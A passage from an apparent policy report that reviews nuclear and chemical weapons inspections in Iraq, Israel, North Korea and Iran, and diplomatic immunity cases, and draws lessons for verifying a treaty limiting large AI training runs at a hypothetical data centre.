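### Spying through the inspectors

Inspectors cannot search a whole country without tips. UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own, so it depended on governments for intelligence, especially the American government. Kay argued that inspectors had to share information in return, because analysts working from photographs form a strange picture of a country unless someone who has been there corrects them. He therefore briefed American and British intelligence officers in Bahrain after inspections, on instructions from UNSCOM's first chairman, Rolf Ekéus.

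The arrangement was open to abuse from the start. During the car-park siege, 27 of the 44 inspectors were Americans, and the team read the seized documents to the State Department by satellite telephone. UN officials in New York ordered the team to stop after two days.

In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of the forces closest to Saddam Hussein for nearly three years. They said they had worked with UNSCOM to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. But the units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam, so the same messages could help someone trying to kill or overthrow him. According to press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association, the information helped the United States choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes.

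*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that in the second operation, American agents used UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. This operation was unrelated to finding banned weapons. UNSCOM had been installing video cameras to watch distant sites, and the technicians who set up the system hid antennas in it to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

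The evidence for both operations is fairly strong, since officials admitted the first and Gellman's sources for the second were government employees and documents. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, also claimed that a team containing nine CIA officers might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus, denied that UNSCOM had spied or helped others spy.

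Iraq had been making such accusations since 1991, when it said a CIA agent was leading Kay's team. Kay denied working for the CIA. In April 1998 Aziz called UNSCOM's makeup "Anglo-American in its basis", according to the Acronym Institute. These complaints were often a pretext, since Iraq had hidden the calutrons before anyone could have used UN cameras to bug it. But by 1999 part of the charge had proved true. That part fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that even a state with nothing to hide may fear inspectors.

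Changing the inspectors' nationalities would not have solved the problem, because a few technicians with access to the cameras were enough to cause it. Only about 14 per cent of UNSCOM's inspectors and support staff were American under Butler, according to Inter Press Service.

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, as Ritter (2000) recounts in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*. Its inspectors would be UN employees, not experts on loan from governments. Its chairman, the former IAEA head Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors. Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three more years.

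### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

With American troops gathering in the region, the Council voted unanimously in November 2002 to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The new resolution cancelled the special rules for presidential sites. Inspectors returned on 27 November and stayed until 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out another 218 at 141 sites. Iraq usually let inspectors in promptly, though Blix complained that it was slow to answer questions about old weapons. Blix's teams also visited places that Western intelligence agencies had recommended. They found something of interest at only three, and no weapons of mass destruction at any.

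American intelligence agencies had issued their main assessment in October 2002. The last column of the table comes largely from the Iraq Survey Group, more than a thousand people who searched Iraq after the invasion, first under Kay and then Duelfer.

| Subject | American assessment, October 2002 | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No evidence of a revival | The programme had ended in 1991 |
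| Chemical | Iraq had weapons and had resumed production | Some empty warheads and old mustard-gas shells | Old munitions, but no sign of production after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile laboratories | No weapons, but gaps in the records | No weapons or mobile laboratories; Iraq had apparently given up the programme by 1996 |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the 150-kilometre limit | One type did, and inspectors had about 70 destroyed | More plans for longer-range missiles |

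The inspectors were much closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies. The agencies were right about missiles, which could be tested and measured, but on the other subjects they relied heavily on assumptions and bad sources. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented the story of the mobile laboratories. Analysts also thought they saw more lorries moving at suspected chemical sites. A presidential commission later pointed out that satellites had been photographing those sites more often, which would have made the traffic appear to grow. State B could make the same mistake if it ordered more pictures of the weather centre and treated everything they showed as new activity.

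Kay told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong." Duelfer added in his final report that Saddam had hoped to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to keep fearing that Iraq was armed. Iraq therefore had reason to hide both his plans and its lack of weapons.

### Proving that nothing is there

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inviting inspectors or keeping proper records. It may have hoped to avoid admitting how many it had owned. From then on, it could not prove the weapons were gone, even when it was telling the truth.

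Gaps in Iraq's records gradually came to be taken as signs of hidden weapons. In 1998 an inspector found an air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. By 2000 the CIA was reporting that Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000). Nobody found a stockpile of that size. The 50,000 chips unaccounted for at the Singaporean firm Megaspeed may likewise reflect a gap in the records rather than a secret cluster.

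The IAEA had warned the Security Council that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country has none of something easy to hide. It said that how much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, many of them corroded. Iraq therefore could not have met a strict demand for proof that no chemical weapons remained, even though it had no active chemical weapons programme.

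How much an empty search should reassure State B depends on how likely the inspectors were to find something if it was there. Let *p* be State B's confidence in its suspicion before the visit, and *d* the chance that inspectors would detect a real secret project. If they find nothing, the confidence should fall to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose State B is 80 per cent sure. An inspection with a 90 per cent chance of detection would lower that to 29 per cent if it found nothing. If State A had a month to empty the building first, the chance of detection might be only 10 per cent, and finding nothing would leave State B 78 per cent sure. The tour of the presidential sites was close to the second case. The hundreds of prompt inspections in 2003 should have reduced suspicion much more.

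Many American officials instead treated the empty sites as evidence of skilful hiding. In the formula, this means setting *d* at zero, so that no inspection can clear anyone. They had reason to be distrustful, since Iraq had lied to inspectors, who failed to identify Al Hakam for four years. But anyone who holds this view should admit it before the inspectors go in, because the inspection can then only find guilt.

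### What the weather centre could borrow

State B should collect its evidence on chip purchases before anyone asks State A for a declaration, and keep the figures to itself. If State A declares 10,000 chips and the suppliers' records show 70,000, the inspectors have the kind of contradiction that exposed Al Hakam. An honest State A would lose nothing. In interviews with the engineers, the inspectors should avoid official translators and let the engineers explain how they would run a large training job on the site.

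Inspectors at a computing centre need to watch the network connection, just as those at Falluja needed to watch a back gate. They should start recording the network traffic when they announce the visit, without waiting to enter the building.

But equipment that records network traffic is even better suited to espionage than UNSCOM's cameras were. State A should be able to examine identical copies of every device, choose at random which copy the inspectors install, and check what data leaves the site. The inspectorate should employ the technicians itself. Governments could give the inspectorate tips, but it should not give them the weather centre's secrets in return.

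State A should also protect itself by inviting a neutral witness and keeping the records when it scraps old chips or erases a large set of files. Iraq destroyed its weapons without witnesses, and that destruction later did almost nothing to prove it had disarmed.

Finally, State B should say in advance what result would satisfy it and what State A would gain. Under the 1991 resolution, the ban on Iraqi oil exports was to end once Iraq had disarmed. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that disarmament alone should end the sanctions, so Iraq could expect little reward for further cooperation. An honest weather service likewise has little reason to admit inspectors if it expects sanctions whatever they find.

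## Israel, North Korea and Iran: what inspectors missed and found

Unlike Iraq, Israel had a legal right to turn inspectors away, because it had signed no treaty that opened its main nuclear site to anyone. North Korea and Iran had signed safeguards agreements with the IAEA, but each could still refuse inspectors entry, dispute what its agreement meant and accept the consequences. All three used this freedom to control when inspectors came, where they went and whether they could take samples.

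### Dimona, 1960–1967

In the late 1950s France secretly helped Israel start building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. In September 1960 the American ambassador flew near the site in a helicopter, and someone on board asked what it was. The Israeli treasury official showing the Americans around said it was a textile plant, an answer made more believable by a real textile plant nearby. More than fifty years later the official told Cohen and Burr that he had made this up on the spot, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015).

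The reactor became public knowledge that December. Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, then described it as a research reactor for developing the Negev, alongside a new institute for research on arid zones, according to the news agency JTA.

A reactor produces plutonium inside its fuel, but making a bomb also requires a reprocessing plant to dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium. The American dispute over Dimona was largely about whether Israel had one. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, describe a US intelligence report of December 1960 that correctly said the project would include such a plant. Every later American report they know of, until the late 1960s, treated the question as open, and nobody has explained why.

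American scientists first visited Dimona in May 1961 and reported that "nothing had been concealed from them". President John F. Kennedy wanted visits every six months, because if they were less frequent, Israel could remove reactor fuel between them to extract plutonium. In July 1963 he wrote to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, warning that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona. The letter is in a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Eshkol took more than six weeks to answer, then accepted regular visits without committing to two a year. The Americans visited about once a year from 1964 to 1969.

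Before the January 1965 visit, the State Department asked for two full days at the site, the reactor's operating records and the right to make independent measurements. Eshkol refused, saying that such terms would prejudice Israeli sovereignty and that the Americans must come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'" (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*). Washington gave way, and the three experts got ten hours on a Saturday. Their hosts ended the visit before the experts had seen inside every building. When the experts asked about uranium purchases abroad, the Israelis said the subject was outside the scope of the visit.

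In 1963, an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that visits without access to internal records could not rule out military use. The inspectors nevertheless reported that there was "no near-term possibility of a weapons development program".

The reprocessing plant occupied six underground floors. According to an account republished by Bunk, the Israelis built false walls around the lifts that led down to it. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that they also built a false control room, where computer-driven instruments displayed invented readings. Hersh relied on anonymous Israeli sources, so the control room is less certain than the plant itself, which Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, exposed in 1986. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* reports that the staff spent weeks preparing for each visit.

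Israel hid its reprocessing plant partly by admitting that it had once planned to build one. Ben-Gurion had told Kennedy in 1961 that Israel planned a small reprocessing plant in three or four years. In 1964, when the real plant was almost finished, the Israeli hosts told the Americans that they had postponed the plan indefinitely, and showed them the space where the plant would have stood. The Americans therefore believed that Israel would need a new political decision and about two years of construction before it could make a bomb, and they looked for signs of that decision.

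In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had completed, or was about to complete, a reprocessing plant at Dimona. The American team that visited six weeks later may not have known about that report. In its preliminary findings, the team stated flatly that no such plant existed or was under construction. Within about a month, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

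These visits did some harm, because American officials wanted to use the findings to reassure Egypt. A tour with almost no chance of finding a hidden plant should have barely changed the officials' suspicions. Cohen and Burr think the terms Kennedy wanted, which included taking samples, could have helped identify suspect work, though they also call the American failure "practically unavoidable". France had misled Washington about what it was supplying, and the visitors did not imagine an ally would go to such lengths.

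State A could build a false control room much more easily. Operators normally follow a computing centre's work on screens, and software can make those screens display a month of fake weather forecasts.

### Why Washington stopped pressing

By 1969 American officials thought Israel had all the components of a nuclear bomb or soon would. According to the National Security Archive, David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that failing to use American leverage would "involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". The obvious leverage was a pending delivery of Phantom fighter jets, but President Richard Nixon declined to use it.

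The last team went to Dimona that July and reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. Its members also blamed their own government, which they said was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". On 26 September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir. No written record of the meeting is available, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a nuclear weapon or announce that Israel had one. The White House then stopped pressing Israel. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, it ended the visits without telling the officials who arranged them, and one of those officials was still trying to schedule another visit in June 1970.

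The United States had not been reassured, but it had decided that confronting Israel would be worse than a secret Israeli bomb. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress it was certain that Israel had nuclear weapons, although American intelligence was convinced that it did.

### North Korea's mismatched samples, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material, including less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

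Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from its extraction. Inconsistencies began to appear in July. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights), but these did not match. Inspectors could also date the plutonium, because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium. Reprocessing removes americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the reprocessing took place. The samples suggested several operations over a number of years.

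Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). The mismatch meant that there had to be other plutonium and other waste somewhere. Inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Blix's staff looked for the waste because it was harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite photographs showed two possible waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. Two IAEA officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and found military equipment in what their hosts called a one-storey building. Photographs taken during construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers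 were covering the ground with earth, removing the road and planting trees.

North Korea said both places were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The objection had some force, since the information came from the United States, with which North Korea had never made peace. But the agency had found the inconsistencies in its own samples before it used the American photographs. Blix offered arrangements to protect military secrets, provided the inspectors could still take samples. He would not accept that a building was exempt from inspection because it held military equipment.

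On 9 February 1993 Blix formally demanded a special inspection of both sites, the agency's first such demand for undeclared sites. Its board called access "essential and urgent" on 25 February. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during an American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it would leave the treaty, blaming American nuclear threats and the agency's partiality. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April.

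The Council responded mildly, voting on 11 May to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, with China and Pakistan abstaining (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct, destroying another source of evidence. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze its programme in exchange for new reactors and fuel oil. The agreement postponed access to the two waste sites by at least five years.

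The inspectors never got into the two sites. The laboratories had shown within months that North Korea's declaration was false, but they could not determine how inaccurate it was without samples from those sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

State A could exploit the same three-month notice period. North Korea was still legally required to admit inspectors after giving notice, because its safeguards agreement stayed in force until the withdrawal took effect, but nobody made it comply. If an AI treaty copied the nuclear withdrawal clause, State A could give notice when inspectors asked to enter, then unlawfully keep them out until its obligations ended. A 90-day run in the weather centre could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations, more than twice California's threshold. An AI treaty would need a way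 to enforce access, or to have the chips switched off, during the notice period.

### Iran's watch factory, 2003

Iran presented the Kalaye Electric Company, in Tehran, as a watch factory. In February 2003 it admitted that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but denied testing centrifuges with nuclear material there or anywhere else.

Inspectors first visited in March, but Iran refused to let them take samples then and again in July. It allowed sampling in August. By then there had been "considerable modification of the premises", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), issued that month. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The inspectors warned that the work might affect their results.

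The swabs still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002. The tests had used 1.9 kilograms of gas missing from two imported cylinders. Iran had earlier suggested that the gas had leaked through faulty valves and evaporated in the summer heat. According to a November IAEA report with the same title, Iran also admitted to one of its uranium conversion experiments only after an analysis of waste had contradicted its account.

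Iran faced pressure beyond the swabs. The agency's board had set an end-of-October deadline, and centrifuge experts had already concluded that nobody could have reached Iran's level of technology from published information and computer simulations alone. AI experts might similarly judge that if State A's engineers knew how to keep a training run going across 70,000 chips, they had probably done it before.

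The highly enriched particles were harder to explain. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* quotes a diplomat who doubted this in 2004 because the contamination was concentrated in particular places, which suggested that someone had brought in material or equipment and later removed it. In 2005, after testing centrifuge parts from Pakistan, the agency found that the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The particles had shown that Iran lied about testing, but the suspicion they raised about highly enriched uranium turned out to be mostly unfounded.

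### Lavizan-Shian, Parchin and Turquzabad

Iran went further at Lavizan-Shian, a former military research centre in Tehran, where it demolished the buildings and removed soil between August 2003 and the spring of 2004. It said the defence ministry had lost a dispute with the city, which wanted the land for a park. Inspectors took soil and plant samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material, but noted that the demolition would have made it very difficult to detect any.

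Some of the equipment had survived elsewhere. In January 2006 inspectors swabbed vacuum pumps at a university linked to the centre and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. Two years later the agency accepted that Iran's account of the contamination was consistent with the evidence it had. Tracking down the pumps was still sensible, and inspectors looking for missing computers could do the same.

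Parchin is a large military complex southeast of Tehran. Iran let inspectors visit selected buildings there in January and November 2005, and they found nothing in their samples. The inspectors later received information that Iran had installed a steel chamber for explosive tests in a building they had not entered. In early 2012 they asked to see the building, but Iran refused. Over the following months, satellites photographed demolition, earth-moving and water running from the building.

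The agency obtained samples more than three years later, in September 2015, as part of the settlement that led to the nuclear deal. Iranian staff took the swabs while the agency watched by camera. Critics said Iran was collecting the evidence against itself, and the agency replied that it had controlled the procedure. Its director general then walked through the building and found it empty and recently renovated. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to establish that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency said Iran's work on the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

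In September 2018, months after Israeli agents had seized Iran's nuclear archive, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused Iran of keeping nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Iranian media said the site was a carpet-cleaning business. Satellite photographs showed that shipping containers had already been removed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples in February 2019 and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. The agency rejected Iran's explanations as not technically credible.

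The longest delay was at Varamin, where Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. The agency asked for access in January 2020, and Iran refused for seven months. Inspectors took samples that September, sixteen years after the demolition, and found processed uranium. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Varamin, Lavizan-Shian and Turquzabad were connected with a secret nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

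In a similar case, Syria allowed inspectors to take samples in 2024 at a place linked to the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. They found "a significant number" of processed uranium particles, according to Space War.

### Why cleaning failed

The IAEA made environmental sampling a routine tool in the mid-1990s, after it had missed Iraq's secret programme. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth and seals it in a bag. At a laboratory, analysts search the dust for uranium particles and measure the isotopes in each one. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. A particle with much more than that came from an enrichment plant, though not necessarily one in the country where the inspector found it.

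A grain of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram. In an invented example, a workshop releases one milligram of these grains, or about 170 million. The owner cleans up 99.99 per cent of them, leaving 17,000. If the inspectors' cloths pick up one in a thousand of those, the laboratory receives about 17, and a single grain can be enough to raise a question that the owner cannot answer.

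Cleaning therefore has to be almost perfect, and the people doing it cannot see what they have missed. The samples from Lavizan-Shian suggest that removing the building and the soil works better. But demolition is visible in satellite images, and it gives inspectors a reason to look for whatever used to be inside.

Sampling has a good record partly because these are the cases in which it worked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, whereas weaker ones repeatedly missed undeclared plants. Some failures may still be undiscovered, since nobody outside Israel and a small French circle could have counted Dimona's hidden plant as a failure in 1967. Still, the contrast between Dimona, where visitors took no independent measurements, and Yongbyon, where inspectors took samples,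 supports Baker's finding.

### What a computing centre would leave behind

Uranium escapes its owner's control, but data in a computing centre usually stays where the operator put it, in a known number of copies. The operator can therefore destroy it without leaving any equivalent of the 17 grains. Overwriting a file once on a working disk is normally enough to make it unrecoverable. If the operator has encrypted everything, destroying the key makes all the copies unreadable in seconds.

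Even the traces that persist are of little use. Solid-state drives, for example, record the total amount of data written to them. A training run regularly saves its progress, so a high total might seem suspicious. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each save takes up about one terabyte, so saving every hour for 90 days would write roughly 2,200 terabytes. But ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, generates 400 terabytes a day, or 36,000 in the same period, so a training run's writes would be hard to detect among those of a real weather service.

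The physical evidence lasts longer. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly State A could remove different kinds of evidence from the 100-megawatt site.

| Evidence | Time State A would need to remove it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model and training data | Minutes, if encrypted | That a training run took place |
| Logs held at the site | Minutes | What ran, and when |
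| 70,000 AI chips | Several days | How much State A could train |
| Transformers and cooling equipment | Weeks or months | How large the site was |
| Foreign suppliers' sales records | Beyond its direct control | What State A bought |
| Engineers' knowledge | It can only frighten them into silence | What they built |

The chips would be awkward to move. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s and weighs about 130 kilograms, so 70,000 chips would fill 8,750 servers weighing more than 1,100 tonnes. If a hundred crews each took an hour to remove a server, they would finish in about three and a half days of continuous work. A host can gain five days under the chemical weapons timetable, which is long enough. But inspectors would be watching the exits for the last three of those days, and a long line of lorries would look much like the convoy at Falluja.

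Inspectors who gained access late could therefore still catch State A lying about its hardware, though probably not about what the hardware had computed. For this reason, an AI treaty should require states to declare their chips precisely and early. North Korea had declared only one extraction, in 1990, and Iran had denied running any tests with nuclear material. Both were caught because these claims were specific enough for laboratory analysis to contradict. If State A has said only that the building is used for weather research, inspectors have much less to check.

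Comparing a site's logs with its power meters would work much like Blix's two gloves. Over 90 days, a 100-megawatt site uses about 216,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the logs describe work that would use only 60,000, something is missing. To hide the gap, State A would have to invent forecasts that gave the same results when rerun, and make the electricity company's meters, the network provider's records and the engineers' recollections agree with the forged logs. A government that owns the electricity company could arrange much of that, whereas North Korea could not change the rate at which plutonium decays.

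Some discrepancies would be innocent. Blix told the Security Council that errors in a country's first declaration were common, and that inspectors usually cleared them up by looking more closely. If a computing centre has replaced its servers twice and lost some old logs, the cause may be poor management rather than secret AI work.

### What trial inspections would need to show

Nobody can say how likely inspectors are to find a hidden training run until they have tried against people who are working hard to hide one. In a useful trial at a working data centre, the host's team would sometimes carry out a forbidden training run and sometimes do only permitted work, without telling the inspectors which. The team should be free to forge logs, display false readings on the operators' screens and put extra servers behind a false wall. If the team is not allowed to deceive the inspectors, the trial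 will repeat the mistake the visitors made at Dimona.

The organisers should also vary the delay before inspectors arrive. Inspectors might do well when they arrive within a day and badly after the 24 days that the Iran deal allowed. If a three-month delay hardly affected their results, a treaty could tolerate long disputes over access. If their success rate fell sharply after an hour's delay, the treaty would need permanent monitors, because no visiting inspectors could arrive quickly enough.

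Inspectors would have to find 29 hidden trial runs in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they detect at least 90 per cent of such runs. If their detection rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9^29, or just under 5 per cent. Each trial run could be much smaller than a real one, which would save money, but a small run may be easier to hide.

False alarms matter as much. Let *a* be the chance that inspectors wrongly report a violation at an innocent site. If *p* is again State B's confidence before the visit and *d* the chance of detecting a real violation, State B's confidence after a positive report should be

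*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

If State B is 20 per cent sure beforehand and *d* is 90 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would raise its confidence to 69 per cent. That is enough to justify a second visit but a poor basis for bombing the building. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise its confidence to 96 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low would take about 300 inspections of innocent sites without a false alarm, so in practice inspectors would need a second, independent test for every suspicious result.

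The trials must also measure what inspectors learn that they don't need to know. In Field Test 34, a 1967 US government exercise, inspectors watched technicians dismantle a mixture of real and fake nuclear weapons. More access helped them spot the fakes but also exposed more secret design information. For a data centre, the organisers could give the inspectors' notes and recordings to intelligence analysts and ask what they reveal about the host's models, customers and military work. Baker argues that states need ways to inspect chips without exposing such secrets. An honest State A would have good reason to refuse a method that exposes them, even if it passes the detection tests.

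Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as governments did with nuclear inspections. The trials could likewise begin with chip counts at a few commercial sites. Engineers from rival countries should take turns hiding the training runs and looking for them, since State A is unlikely to trust a method that only State B's allies have tried to beat.

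## How diplomatic immunity and allied states block searches

Inspectors cannot do their job if State A can keep them out. Diplomatic immunity would not normally help it do that, because immunity protects what a state has in other countries, and the weather centre is in State A. A powerful ally would help much more. Immunity would matter, though, if State A moved some of its computers abroad.

### What an embassy protects

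Almost every state has joined the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). Article 22 makes an embassy's premises inviolable, so the host country's police may enter only if the head of the mission agrees. They may not search the building, its contents or the embassy's cars. The article has no exception for emergencies or for strong evidence of a crime. Article 29 protects diplomats from arrest, and Article 27 forbids the host from opening the diplomatic bag, which can be a large crate.

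Article 24 protects an embassy's archives and documents at any time and wherever they are, even after the embassy has closed. Denza explains in *Inviolability of the Archives* that the host must leave the archives alone and protect them from interference by others. The convention does not define archives, so State A could claim that a trained AI model stored in its embassy was part of its archives. State B would reply that the model had nothing to do with diplomacy. No court appears to have decided the question.

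Article 41 of the convention requires diplomats to obey local law and not to use the embassy for purposes incompatible with its functions. If they misuse the embassy, the building keeps its protection, but the host may expel any diplomat without giving a reason, or break off relations. In its 1980 ruling on Iran's seizure of American diplomats, the International Court of Justice called diplomatic law a "self-contained regime" that provides its own remedies for abuse.

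A diplomatic passport alone would not protect State A's chief engineer from arrest on a visit to State B. State B must first have accepted the engineer as a diplomat, which it can refuse to do.

### Islamabad, London and Quito

In February 1973 Pakistan told the Iraqi ambassador it had evidence that Iraq was bringing in arms under diplomatic immunity and storing them in its embassy in Islamabad. The ambassador refused to allow a search. Armed police searched the embassy anyway and found crates containing about 300 submachine guns and a large amount of ammunition. Pakistan expelled the ambassador and recalled its own from Baghdad. Finding the weapons did not make the search lawful, because Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires the ambassador's consent regardless of what the police find. Iraq never took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, where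 it would have had to explain why the weapons were in its embassy.

Britain obeyed the rule in a harder case. On 17 April 1984 someone inside the Libyan mission in London fired on demonstrators and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Police surrounded the building but did not storm it. Thousands of Britons were living in Libya, and Libyan forces had surrounded the British embassy in Tripoli. On 22 April Britain broke off relations and gave the Libyans a week to leave. About 30 people came out on 27 April and flew home with their bags unopened. Once the building had lost its protection, police searched it and found weapons and signs that someone had fired from a window. No criminal court has convicted anyone of the murder.

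On 5 April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and seized Jorge Glas, a former vice president of Ecuador. Mexico had granted him asylum earlier that day. Glas had twice been convicted of corruption and had lived in the embassy since December, according to Reuters' *Mexico tells World Court Ecuador embassy raid was illegal* (2024). Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador and sued it at the International Court of Justice. At the hearings Ecuador accused Mexico of blatant interference in its affairs by sheltering a fugitive, as Mexico News Daily's *Mexico and Ecuador face off at the International Court of Justice* reported. The Organization of American States condemned the raid by 29 votes to 1, with only Ecuador voting against.

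The International Court of Justice has still not ruled on Ecuador's raid on the Mexican embassy. In May 2024 the judges declined to order emergency measures because Ecuador had publicly promised up to three times to respect international law, and they considered those promises binding, according to AméricaEconomía. Ecuador's written defence was due in January 2026. In November 2026 El Imparcial's *Batalla legal de México vs Ecuador ante la Corte Internacional* (2026) still described the case as open. Glas remains in prison, and El Imparcial's *Jueza que avaló la entrada de policías a la embajada de México* (2026) reports that an Ecuadorian judge upheld the arrest as legal. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has made any improvement in relations conditional on Ecuador admitting that it violated Glas's asylum, according to El Telégrafo's *México condiciona el diálogo con Ecuador a un “desagravio”*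 (2026).

Pakistan and Ecuador got what they wanted by raiding embassies, while Britain held back and let a killer go. Britain's caution was still reasonable, because every government's own embassies depend on the same rule. But waiting for evidence was less risky for Britain than for State B, because guns leave marks on a building, whereas embassy staff with five days to pack could erase every disk.

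A host government can sometimes enter an embassy by waiting until the other government consents. Ecuador sheltered Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, in its London embassy from 2012. Britain suggested in 2012 that a law passed after Fletcher's murder would let it end the embassy's protected status, but it never used the law. In 2019 Ecuador withdrew Assange's asylum and invited the British police in.

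### Servers in an embassy basement

An embassy is too small for a leading AI project but could hold enough chips to exceed a strict treaty's limit. In its embassy in State B, State A could run about 700 H100-equivalents on one megawatt. At the speed assumed for the weather centre, they would take 41 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and more than 11 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The chips could arrive in diplomatic bags, as the Iraqi guns apparently did.

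State B could not search the basement, but it would probably notice the power use, because its own electricity company would supply the megawatt and few embassies need that much. State B could ask for an explanation and expel the ambassador if the answer was poor.

The diplomats who negotiated the convention in 1961 had a similar worry about radio. Only technically advanced states then operated transmitters in their embassies. According to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introduction to the treaty, other states feared that these embassies would broadcast propaganda from buildings the host could not control. The convention lets an embassy install a transmitter only with the host's consent. Governments could adopt the same rule for AI servers above a certain size. It would be easier to agree on than a right to search embassies, because it would leave the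 building's protection intact and still make unapproved servers a clear violation.

### Data embassies

A data embassy extends this kind of protection to a computer room with no diplomats in it. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, keeps copies of essential records, such as its population and land registers, in a Luxembourg government data centre so that its government can survive another attack or an invasion. A room of backup servers is not a diplomatic mission and so is not protected by the Vienna Convention, which is why the two countries needed a separate treaty. Under their agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the room without Estonia's permission.

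Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar on a much larger scale. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes a draft law that the country's communications regulator published in April 2025, which defines three types of hub. A private hub would rest on an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government using it. An outside operator would run an extended hub under shared oversight. In a virtual hub, an approved provider would host a foreign customer's systems under the law of the customer's home country, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*.

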